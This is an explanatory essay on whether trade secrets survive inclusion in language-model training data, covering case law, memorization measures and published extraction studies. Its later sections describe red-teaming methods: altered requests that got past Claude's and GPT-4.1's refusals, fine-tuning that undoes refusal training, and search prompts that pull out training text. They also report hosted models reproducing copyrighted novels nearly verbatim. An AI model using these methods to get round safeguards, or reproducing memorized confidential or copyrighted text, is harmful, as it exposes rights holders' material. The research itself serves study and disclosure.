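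In 2013 another English judge, Colin Birss, had to decide how far Jacob's ruling went. Flavio Garcia and two other academics had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a secret algorithm that many cars used to check that the right key was present. barnoldlaw (2013), a legal blog, reports that they told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, offered to help develop a replacement, and planned to publish nine months later. Volkswagen asked the court to stop them. Motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) explains that the judge thought the right to confidentiality probably belonged to Thales, which had devised the algorithm, and added Thales to the case.

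Jacob's ruling would probably have protected the academics if they had bought a key and cut open its chip, but they took the algorithm from Tango Programmer, a program for making car keys. According to the security blogger Cybergibbons in *Reverse engineering Megamos Crypto?*, the program had been available since at least 2009. Birss thought that its makers had probably obtained the algorithm dishonestly and that the academics should have realised this. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* describes how he distinguished the coin-mechanism case and found a likely breach of confidence. He granted an interim injunction against publishing the full paper. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

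This decision comes closest to the coatings firm's problem. Anyone could buy Tango Programmer, which had contained the algorithm in machine-readable form for years. Birss still treated the algorithm as confidential, because its owner had not put it there. If the firm's page reached a developer through a thief, the same reasoning could apply to a person who extracts it and has reason to suspect where it came from. The ruling offers only limited support, because Birss was deciding only what to do until a trial, had to weigh the risk that publication would help people steal cars, and was dealing with academics who knew exactly what they had found.

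### When a sale makes a product's contents public

The European Patent Office considers a similar question about products on sale when it decides whether an invention is new, as a patent requires. If a product on the market made the invention available to the public before the inventor applied, a patent would take away something that people were already free to use. Availability is therefore enough to rule out a patent, even if nobody ever examined the product. Trade secret protection depends instead on whether the owner still has an advantage that competitors couldn't easily obtain.

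The office also once gave great weight to the effort an analysis would take. In decision T 461/88 (1991), one of its boards of appeal considered a control program stored on a microchip in a machine sold to a single buyer. Analysing the chip was possible in theory but would have taken person-years, and the buyer was highly unlikely to have found this worth paying for. The board held that the sale had not made the program available to the public.

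The office's highest body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, rejected the part of that reasoning that relied on the buyer's likely lack of interest in opinion G 1/92 the following year. It held that a product's composition becomes public if a skilled person can analyse and reproduce the product, whether or not that person has any particular reason to analyse it. Effort still mattered, because the Enlarged Board also wrote of discovering the composition and reproducing the product "without undue burden". In decision T 952/92 (1994), a lower board read this phrase narrowly, holding that the amount of work needed for the analysis was in principle irrelevant, provided that the techniques existed at the time.

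In G 1/23, decided in July 2025, the Enlarged Board considered products that people could buy and test but couldn't make. The patent covered a material for encasing solar cells, and the opponent relied on a polymer that was already on sale. The patent's owner replied that the polymer didn't count, because a skilled person couldn't have reproduced it without knowing how the manufacturer made it. The Enlarged Board rejected this argument. Taken strictly, it would exclude practically every material, since even a skilled chemist has to start from ingredients that somebody else made. A product on the market therefore counts even if nobody else could analyse and reproduce it, and so does any technical information about it that was available to the public.

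In about 34 years, the office thus went from treating a product's contents as not public if a buyer would have needed years of work to find them out, to treating products as public even if no buyer could have copied them. The later decisions should not be applied directly to trade secrets, because a release would then count as disclosing everything a skilled person could extract from the weights, however long it took and however little reason anyone had to try. The coatings firm has lost little if the only way to its recipe is ten years of searching by somebody who doesn't know the recipe is there. In principle, a release could make the recipe too public to patent but leave it secret enough to protect against a former employee.

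A patent examiner looks at what people could have learned before a fixed date, so an extraction method invented later doesn't affect the decision. Trade secret protection has no such cutoff, so a later method can still end it.

G 1/92 also draws a distinction that seems to suit models. The Enlarged Board held that a product on sale discloses its composition and internal structure, but not characteristics that appear only under specially chosen outside conditions. If every prompt counted as such a condition, the weights would disclose only the numbers. But a chemist also has to put a polymer in solvents or under X-rays to analyse it, and the Enlarged Board counts the composition this reveals as disclosed. A prompt that brings out a stored page is more like the chemist's test. A prompt that gets new advice about an unfamiliar resin seems closer to a chosen condition, because the answer depends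 on a problem the user supplied.

### Where the comparison with object code breaks down

Much of the comparison between weights and object code is sound. An automatic process makes both from documents that people could read, and the maker releases the result but keeps the documents. Anyone with a copy can run it without understanding it, and can study it privately for as long as they like. The American decisions support the rule that, in both cases, the maker gives up the product and whatever others can readily learn by studying it, but not everything that went into making it.

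The comparison fails first because decompiling and extraction recover different things. Decompiling the mixing machine's software yields a working equivalent of the whole program, which must include the 60 and the 40. A language model would run just as well without the firm's page in its training data, so there is no guarantee that the page can be recovered. Extraction recovers scattered parts of the data, and nobody knows in advance which parts.

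This changes what an expert can tell a court. If a program has 10,000 lines and a specialist can reconstruct 100 a day, she will have all of it in a hundred days. Now suppose that a model trained on ten million pages and that a hundred days of searching recovers 5,000 of them, or one in 2,000. That rate can't be used to predict when the coating recipe will come out, which may be in the first hour or never. In North Carolina, witnesses could make sworn statements about the software as a whole because all of it was about equally hard to read. With weights, an expert has to test whether the particular document can be recovered.

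It is also harder to check whether training data has been recovered correctly from a model's weights. A person who decompiles a program can compile the result and run it beside the original, and copies of many physical products can be compared with the original too. *USA*, a guide to recent trade secret developments (Gershenson and Pope, 2026), mentions a YouTuber called LabCoatz who spent a year working out a "chemically identical" recipe for Coca-Cola. He could compare each attempt with a bottle from a shop. The engineer with a page about marine paint cannot check it unless she can tell whose paint it describes.

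Other differences make weights less protective than object code. Gershenson and Pope note that companies in early AI lawsuits have compared their secrets with the source code of compiled software, which stays secret because decompiling is difficult. They think the comparison weakens when the product is built to give complete and helpful answers, since a user may get the secret just by asking. They are writing about the hidden instructions of a hosted chatbot, but the point applies at least as well to downloaded weights, which come without the host's filters. Decompiling even a simple program takes skill, but a user may need none to extract a page that the model has memorized strongly.

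The clearest difference between these cases and a released model is who owned the secret. In most of these cases it belonged to the company that sold the product, and courts could fairly say that the seller had taken a risk. Chicago Lock Company sold locks whose serial numbers corresponded to secret key codes. Locksmiths who opened a customer's lock would note the code in case the customer lost the key again. A locksmith called Fanberg collected these notes from other locksmiths and published them as a manual. The company sued and lost. IPWatchdog (2017) explains that by selling the locks, the company had exposed them to this kind of reverse engineering. The coatings firm sold nothing, and the developer was the one who took a risk with the firm's recipe. The firm may not know that the model exists.

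The manual also shows how pieces of information recovered separately can add up. Each locksmith knew only a few codes, which posed little threat to anyone. If thousands of people extracted scattered passages from the same weights and somebody published them in a searchable collection, a competitor could find the recipe by searching for the name of the resin, however hard the recipe had been to extract.

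## How to measure what a model has memorized

If the coatings firm sues over a released model, someone will have to tell the court how hard it is to extract the recipe. That requires measuring how much that model memorized of one document. Researchers have also measured how much information a model can hold in total, which is simpler but much easier to misuse.

### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carrying 11 bits of information. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. If it gives the correct next token a probability of one half instead of 1 in 2,048,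 it has memorized 10 of the 11 bits. The researchers added up the memorized bits over all the strings. As they trained on more strings, the total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

The figure is less certain than it looks. The models had at most 20 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large model has today, and Morris and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other data, designs or training methods. It is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

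Estimates of how much factual information a model can store also differ. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. They argue that such studies trained and tuned their models too little. In their own experiments, the width a one-layer model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could store many more. But width doesn't measure the model's full size, because the vocabulary also has weights and grew with the number of facts. They also showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, far more often than a model would see a recipe that appears once on the internet.

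Even a rough figure shows the scale. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters can hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. At about four bytes per token, the training text comes to roughly 60 terabytes, so the model has room for about 0.05 percent of it. (Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only 7 terabytes on disk, which would raise the share to 0.45 percent.)

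Such a model could still contain the firm's page, because 0.05 percent is an average. The average would be the same whether the model stored a faint trace of every page or stored one page in 2,000 whole and nothing of the rest. At 2,000 bytes a page, 31.5 gigabytes would hold nearly 16 million pages.

Models memorize some passages better than others. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more English text than it could hold, it typically memorized the passages with the rarest words best. One was a stray piece of Japanese, which the model reproduced in full from a single token. The researchers had removed duplicates from the training data, so repetition couldn't explain this. A model might also memorize a technical document especially well if it is full of unusual product names.

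A secret can also contain much less information than the page it is on. A model that has already learned what paint recipes usually look like needs to store only the details it couldn't predict. If the silane content could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent in steps of 0.1, recording that it is 3.2 takes fewer than 7 bits. The temperature and length of the hold take a few bits each, so most of what the firm wants to protect would fit in two or three bytes.

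Capacity is more informative when the training set is small. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million parameters could hold 5 megabytes. A thousand pages of company documents take up about 2 megabytes, so a company that fine-tunes on those pages and publishes the adapter can't argue that it was too small to hold them.

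### Prompting with the start of a passage

The usual test for a particular text is discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training text in two, prompts the model with the first part, and checks whether it produces the second part word for word. Each part is commonly fifty tokens (about 37 words). The model picks the most probable token at every step, so one attempt gives a yes-or-no result. Developers routinely report the results when they release a model. Because the tester already has the opening, the test shows what the former supplier with half the page could extract, but little about what a stranger could.

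A single attempt can also miss text that is easy to extract. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted the open model Pythia 12B with fifty tokens from its training data and took the most probable token at each step. The model produced the next 36 tokens correctly. The correct token after that was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the original and the test counted it as a failure. When the model instead sampled from its forty most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage.

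Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how many tries it takes to get the text. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed for a 95 percent chance, log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.001, that is 2,995 tries. When *p* is small, the number is close to 3 / *p*.

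| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 95 percent chance | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2 percent | 17 | Under a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 35 days |
| 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> | About 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 95 billion years |

The *p* in the formula is the generation probability, so anyone with the weights can calculate the number of tries without making any. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched the formula.

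They deliberately don't say how many tries should count as safe. A developer might accept easy extraction of generic phrases but not of personal details. One option they suggest is to limit how many queries each user may send, so that extraction would take more tries than an attacker can make, but a developer can't enforce such a limit if it publishes the weights.

The formula also counts only the tries needed to produce the text, not the work of recognizing it among the other outputs. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate with a payment system, but the engineer looking for the recipe has no such check.

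### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorized it, for example when the prompt supplies the passage and asks the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the model exactly repeated 70.1 percent of passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of passages that were not in it. An expert who reported only the first figure could make it look like evidence of memorization.

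The problem also affects more serious methods. One published technique searches for a short string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version of this technique, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The string they used contained several of Brunson's words.

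Their remedy is a matched comparison, which has five steps:

1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the way of choosing tokens, and the false-positive rate, which is how often the test may wrongly call an unseen text memorized.
2. Collect control texts that resemble the text under test in source, format and length but that the model can't have trained on. To test Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data of OLMo 2 32B ended.
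3. Score every control. The score is usually the probability of the second part of the passage, given the first.
4. Score the text under test in the same way and count the controls that score at least as high. Add one to that count and divide by the number of controls plus one. The result is the conformal *p*-value (not the same as the *p* in the formula for tries).
5. Claim that the model memorized the text only if the conformal *p*-value is no higher than the false-positive rate chosen at the start.

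With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, at most four controls may score as high as the text, because four give 5/5,001, just under 0.1 percent, and a fifth would raise that to 6/5,001, about 0.12 percent.

If the model never saw the text, the text is in effect one more control, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, whatever the distribution of scores, provided the controls are comparable to the text.

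The coatings firm might have good controls in its own files, because recipes that never left the firm would share the leaked page's layout and house style. With only 99 of them, though, the lowest possible *p*-value would be 1 in 100, so the firm couldn't support a claim at a false positive rate below 1 percent. The rate also applies to each text separately. A firm that tests 2,000 pages at 0.1 percent should expect about two to pass even if the model saw none of them, so the developer's lawyers should ask how many pages the firm tested.

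As with a failed extraction, a failed test doesn't prove that the model didn't memorize the page.

### Short passages and long ones

The matched comparison matters most for short passages. When Cooper and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages by choosing the most probable token each time, it correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions were false positives, though the comparison can't show which ones.

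With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74 percent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 percent. Even that was an overestimate, because the one control the model reproduced contained text from its training data.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token passage counted as memorized only if the model gave it a probability above 95 percent, while a 50-token passage needed a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. By this measure, the longer passages revealed more memorization, although the model produced them far less often.

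This is a problem for trade secrets, because the valuable part is often short. "3.2 percent" is only a few tokens, and a model may produce it by luck or from general knowledge of chemistry. To show that the model memorized the page, the firm would have to rely on the surrounding wording, which might be worth nothing to a competitor.

Poor controls can also bias the estimate in either direction. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from the training period. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing those 12 raised their estimate of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. Contaminated controls therefore make memorization look rarer, which helps a developer that denies it. Controls that are harder to predict than the text under test make memorization look more common, which helps a party alleging it. If the firm compared its conventional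 recipe with rambling workshop notes, the recipe might look memorized only because it is easier to predict.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares how probable a continuation is after its own opening with how probable it is, on average, after other openings from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, rather than because it memorized the sentence. In tests of OPT and Llama models, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorized did not meet the paper's criterion.

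This method doesn't need control documents, but it could miss the pages that are easiest to extract, which matters if they contain secrets. If a model had memorized a page so strongly that it produced the page after all sorts of prompts, the page would look common and fail the test.

Researchers also disagree about how much extraction proves. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on enough deduplicated text completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, and concluded that generalization explained all the successful extractions in those conditions. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen passages may have included near-copies of training text, and that a negative result for one extraction method doesn't carry over to others. Their second point is stronger for the coatings firm, because tests of small models on 64-token snippets reveal little about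 whether a much larger model memorized one particular page.

### When one book is the question

The Wikipedia test estimates a rate across thousands of passages, but a novelist or a coatings firm wants to know about one document. To test individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared each training book with a later one by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each run of 50 tokens in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the earlier one.

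The researchers first had to remove the later books' quotations from other works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen in training.

The thresholds ranged from 10<sup>-21</sup> for *The Da Vinci Code* down to 10<sup>-27</sup> for *The Hunger Games*. Even a probability of 10<sup>-27</sup> for a 50-token passage means the model gave each correct token a probability of about 29 percent on average. That is good prediction for a novel, where the next word is hard to predict, and no passage of the author's own prose in the control book had a higher probability.

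This method has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the threshold is the highest value in a single control book, and a different control book might have given a higher one. The method can also find little or nothing in a book the model was trained on. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data, only one run of 50 tokens passed the threshold.

The results for books also show why averages mislead. Morris and colleagues predict that when a model has trained on more than about a hundred tokens per parameter, a simple test of how well it predicts an average text can't reveal whether that text was in the training data. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example trained on over two hundred tokens per parameter. *The Hunger Games* is not an average text, because fans and reviewers quote it all over the internet. The coating recipe may be much closer to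 average.

### Memorized, extractable and readily ascertainable

Passages just above the thresholds for these books count as memorized, even though random sampling would take impractically long to produce them. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. A text qualifies only if a matched comparison gives valid evidence that the model memorized it and a fixed procedure would almost certainly generate it within a realistic number of tries. Their example is a 95 percent chance within 100,000 tries, which requires a probability of about 3 in 100,000 per try. By those standards, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent is extractable.

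Besides sampling at random, Cooper and colleagues used a search that keeps the most promising continuations at each step and takes about as much computation as 20 random tries. It recovered some passages that 100,000 random tries would probably have missed. An expert who reports a low generation probability has therefore shown that random sampling would be slow, but another method might still be fast.

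The new definition resembles the trade secret test. Both depend on what someone could get with realistic effort, not on what is possible only in theory, but the law may allow much more effort. At 1,000 tries a second, 100,000 tries take less than two minutes. The Connecticut court that decided the metal seals case found that a few months of work didn't make the seals a secret. In 35 days at the same speed, a competitor could extract a passage with a probability of one in a billion. A passage can therefore fail the researchers' illustrative standard and still be readily ascertainable.

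However, the researchers' count assumes that the person already has the right prompt. If the engineer had to try a million possible openings 100,000 times each, she would need more than three years at that speed and would then have 100 billion outputs to sort through. The number of tries per prompt reflects little of this extra work, which is often the larger part of the effort for an outsider.

Legally, whether the recipe is still secret depends on how hard it is to get from the model, even if the model derived the figures from published chemistry rather than memorizing them. The matched comparison matters when the firm tries to hold the developer responsible, because the firm then has to show that the figures came from its page.

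### What the tests miss

All these tests check for specific wording, so a model that explained the recipe accurately in its own words could score close to zero on every one.

Allowing small differences in wording doesn't solve this. In one version of their test, Cooper and colleagues let up to 5 of the 50 tokens differ. An otherwise exact continuation that changed 3.2 to 4.8 and "forty minutes" to "ten minutes" could still count as a match, while a loose paraphrase with the right numbers wouldn't. They acknowledge that researchers use simple measures partly because it is hard to score similarity of meaning without confusing memorization with generalization.

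A model can also store a fact without storing any particular text that states it. Basareh and colleagues trained their models on three-part facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and counted a fact as memorized if the third part was the model's top answer given the first two. For the coatings firm, the parts might be the name of the paint, its silane content, and 3.2 percent. The firm could check whether the model gives 3.2 a higher probability than other plausible figures, and run the same check on paints whose recipes never leaked. Short answers are often right by chance, so one correct figure would prove little, but twenty from one formula would be hard to explain that way.

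The largest gap is that no one can test for a text without already having it. The firm may not know that its page leaked. The developer has the training data, so in principle it could score every text, but that would mean running the model over trillions of tokens again. Even then, the developer would learn which texts the model had memorized without learning which of them were secret. Tiwari and colleagues say their method doesn't cover discovering unknown records. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one text can affect the weights during training, protects even texts that nobody tests, but a developer can't add it to a model that has already been trained.

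Someone who downloads the model can look for memorized text without a list of passages to check, by generating output in bulk and examining it.

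## What researchers have extracted from released models, and at what cost

### Starting from nothing

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, recovered training text from models without knowing any of it beforehand. They had noticed that models tend to output training text just after a stretch of very uncertain next-token predictions. They used a program to search for short nonsense strings that keep the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which requires full access to the weights. When they ran 500 of these prompts on Llama 2 70B, 22.2 percent of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appear in public collections of training text.

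The 22 percent figure means that 111 outputs contained a match, not that anyone recovered 22 percent of the training data. Strings of 20 random tokens produced matches in 10.8 percent of outputs, so the search accounts for only about half of the figure. The search tried up to 51,200 candidates for each prompt, on hardware that anyone can rent.

This counts as recovery by a skilled person starting from nothing, but it would be less useful against the coatings firm than it looks. The recovered text was often software metadata, factual summaries or formal institutional prose, and the researchers recognized it as training text only by looking it up in public datasets. A competitor could find the firm's page in those datasets without the model if the page is there, and otherwise couldn't use the same lookup to recognize it as training text.

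Models reproduce far less training data when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three models whose entire training data is public, so they could check every output against all of it. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were at least 50 tokens long and copied whole from a training document. When they prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training document, the rate was 14 to 52 in 10,000.

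The exception was a model given no prompt. In three of four tests, it reproduced about as much training text as when given the opening of a document, or more. Most of this text was licences, computer code and templates that occur many times in the data. A boatyard owner asking about paint is therefore unlikely to get the firm's recipe by accident, at least from models like these, which continue text and have not been trained as chatbots.

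One of the three models was made by training another of them further, mostly on Danish text. The extra training only modestly reduced long verbatim copying from the original data, so a developer can't count on later training to prevent a model from reproducing text it learned earlier.

### Books from downloaded weights

Most of what researchers know about extracting particular documents comes from books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000. The study took 394 days of graphics processor time for just over 3,000 tests,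 about three hours each.

Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, reproduced only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in its training data. That average is a poor guide to individual books, because the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel. For 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, the model would produce the correct next 50 tokens at least half the time.

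The method did not misclassify good prediction as memorization when tested on a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained. The model gave every passage of the author's own prose a probability below one in a quadrillion.

These results apply to someone who already holds part of the text, and how much they hold can matter a great deal. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts, which are about two pages long. A former supplier who has one line of the coating recipe may therefore extract much less from the same model than one who has half the page.

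To extract *Harry Potter*, the researchers typed "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line, and had a program repeatedly feed the model's output back to it, keeping the eight most probable continuations at each step. The only other help they gave was the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output scored 0.992 against the book, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The program was about 100 lines of standard code, and repeating the procedure with the same settings should produce the same text.

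A competent programmer who had never owned the book could do this. Cooper and colleagues call it an extreme case and point out that there are easier ways to pirate a novel. That is some reassurance to a publisher, but it doesn't help the coatings firm, whose recipe a competitor can't buy or pirate elsewhere.

### The same books from hosted models

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights doesn't necessarily prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to send altered versions of the request. For *Harry Potter*, they sent 258 versions to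 Claude and 5,179 to GPT-4.1. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | 821 words | $1.37 |

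The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped at the end of the first chapter but produced more of the book when the researchers started again at each chapter.

Researchers extracted much less of most of the other books, usually 10 percent or less. Grok 3 produced 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* at a cost of $42.36. That is still about 3,700 words, several times the length of the firm's page. Extraction of one novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with all four models.

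The Gemini and Grok results come closest to what anyone can get with ordinary prompts, because the researchers didn't have to get around refusals before either model started reproducing text. But they worked through the companies' programming interfaces and limited the length of each reply to avoid output filters. In some early runs, Gemini also stopped returning text partway through, until they changed its settings and reworded their requests. Repeating this would take the opening of a famous book and some programming skill, and a casual user of the chatbots might recover much less. The Claude result took more persistence and some knowledge of how to get around refusals.

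Open weights still make extraction easier. The search that kept the eight best continuations of *Harry Potter* isn't available through these companies' interfaces. Ahmed and colleagues also say the open-weight experiments were significantly cheaper. The hosted systems changed over time, so the researchers had to finish within a few weeks to keep their results consistent.

A company hosting a model can also respond to reports of extraction. The researchers told the four companies about their findings in September and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chatbot, though the researchers don't attribute this to their warning. The procedure still worked on some systems in December.

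However, hosting offers less protection for a secret the host doesn't know about than for a novel. Google's system sometimes returned an empty reply when it detected that Gemini was reciting copyrighted text. Such a filter presumably needs something to compare the output with. Google can obtain a copy of *Harry Potter*, but a host that doesn't know it trained on the coating recipe has no reason to block the recipe.

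### When the tester already has the whole text

In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly prompts a model to reproduce a passage. The first prompt contains a summary of the passage, the names of its characters and its opening sentence. A second model then compares the attempt with the real passage and writes hints about what is missing or invented, without quoting the original. The system repeats this up to five times.

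With GPT-4.1, the average score on copyrighted books rose from 0.38 to 0.47. The score measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1. Scores did not clearly improve on five books published after the models' training, which suggests that the hints weren't simply revealing the text.

Only someone with the original can write the hints. The coatings firm could use this method to gather evidence that a model had memorized its page. A competitor who could write the hints would already have the recipe, so the result would only confirm it.

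### The dispute over fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could reproduce over 80 percent of a book by an author it wasn't fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, and gave the models summaries of 81 books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They collected 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words and counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any matching run of five or more words. The highest coverage was 85 to 90 percent, and the longest matching passage in a single output was over 460 words.

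In September 2026 Cooper, the 200-book study's lead author, published a detailed objection, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. It argues that the coverage figure isn't valid evidence of memorization. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words. A five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", can easily be a coincidence, particularly when the outputs total a hundred times the length of the book.

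The prompts may also have given away some of the text. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt and kept its names and order of events, so a good model could sometimes rebuild a phrase from the summary's words. Liu and colleagues removed matches that copied five consecutive words from the prompt, but not phrases the model reassembled from scattered words. Cooper found that reported coverage was 20 to 51 percent in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, even though no output had copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

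Cooper also complains that the paper left out the cost, which he estimates at $11,500 to $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. That money buys fragments, possibly out of order, and putting them together requires the book itself. But he accepts that the long passages are real and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a huge amount of memorized text.

A revised version of the paper adds some of what he found missing. When Liu and colleagues tested authors who weren't in the fine-tuning data, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in matches of at least 50. Since average coverage was 48.5 percent, passages of 50 words or more made up only about 3 percent of a book on average. But with GPT-4o, such passages covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

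The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared books with outputs the models wrote for unrelated books and found average coverage of about 11 percent. This measures coincidence but not leakage from the prompt, because the prompts summarized a different book. On leakage, they report that the similarity between a summary and its excerpt barely predicts the length of the model's longest match. That helps to defend the long passages, which Cooper doesn't dispute, but is little help with the short ones. Running the entire procedure on books newer than the models would be a much better test.

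Cooper seems right about the headline figure, so a court shouldn't read 85 percent coverage as 85 percent of a book recovered. The more important finding for open weights is that training a model to refuse doesn't remove what it has memorized. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published both before and after training it as an assistant. Coverage was 92 percent in the original version, with one passage of 2,680 words, and between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the assistant version. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

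Some of that rise may reflect short matches rather than recovered training text. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories also raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, without lengthening its longest copied passage. But Ko and colleagues found a similar effect when measuring exact 50-token matches. They fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama 3 70B on questions paired with the wrong answers, then prompted it with their nonsense strings. Six percent of outputs contained a match, compared with at most 1.2 percent for the other methods they tried.

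Teaching a model to refuse requests for confidential text before publishing its weights makes extraction less convenient, but not impossible. Someone who fine-tunes the model to extract the confidential text doesn't need to have it already. Liu and colleagues did need each book to write their prompts, however, so their results belong with those that require part of the text.

### What makes a model memorize a text

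Repetition strongly affects how much of a text a model memorizes. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's average coverage and its number of Goodreads ratings. Popular books may be easier to memorize for other reasons, but smaller-scale evidence also points to repetition. The seven largest models in the 200-book study had memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both containing famous lines that are widely quoted online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce the Bible verses and the Barack Obama speech quoted in one such book.

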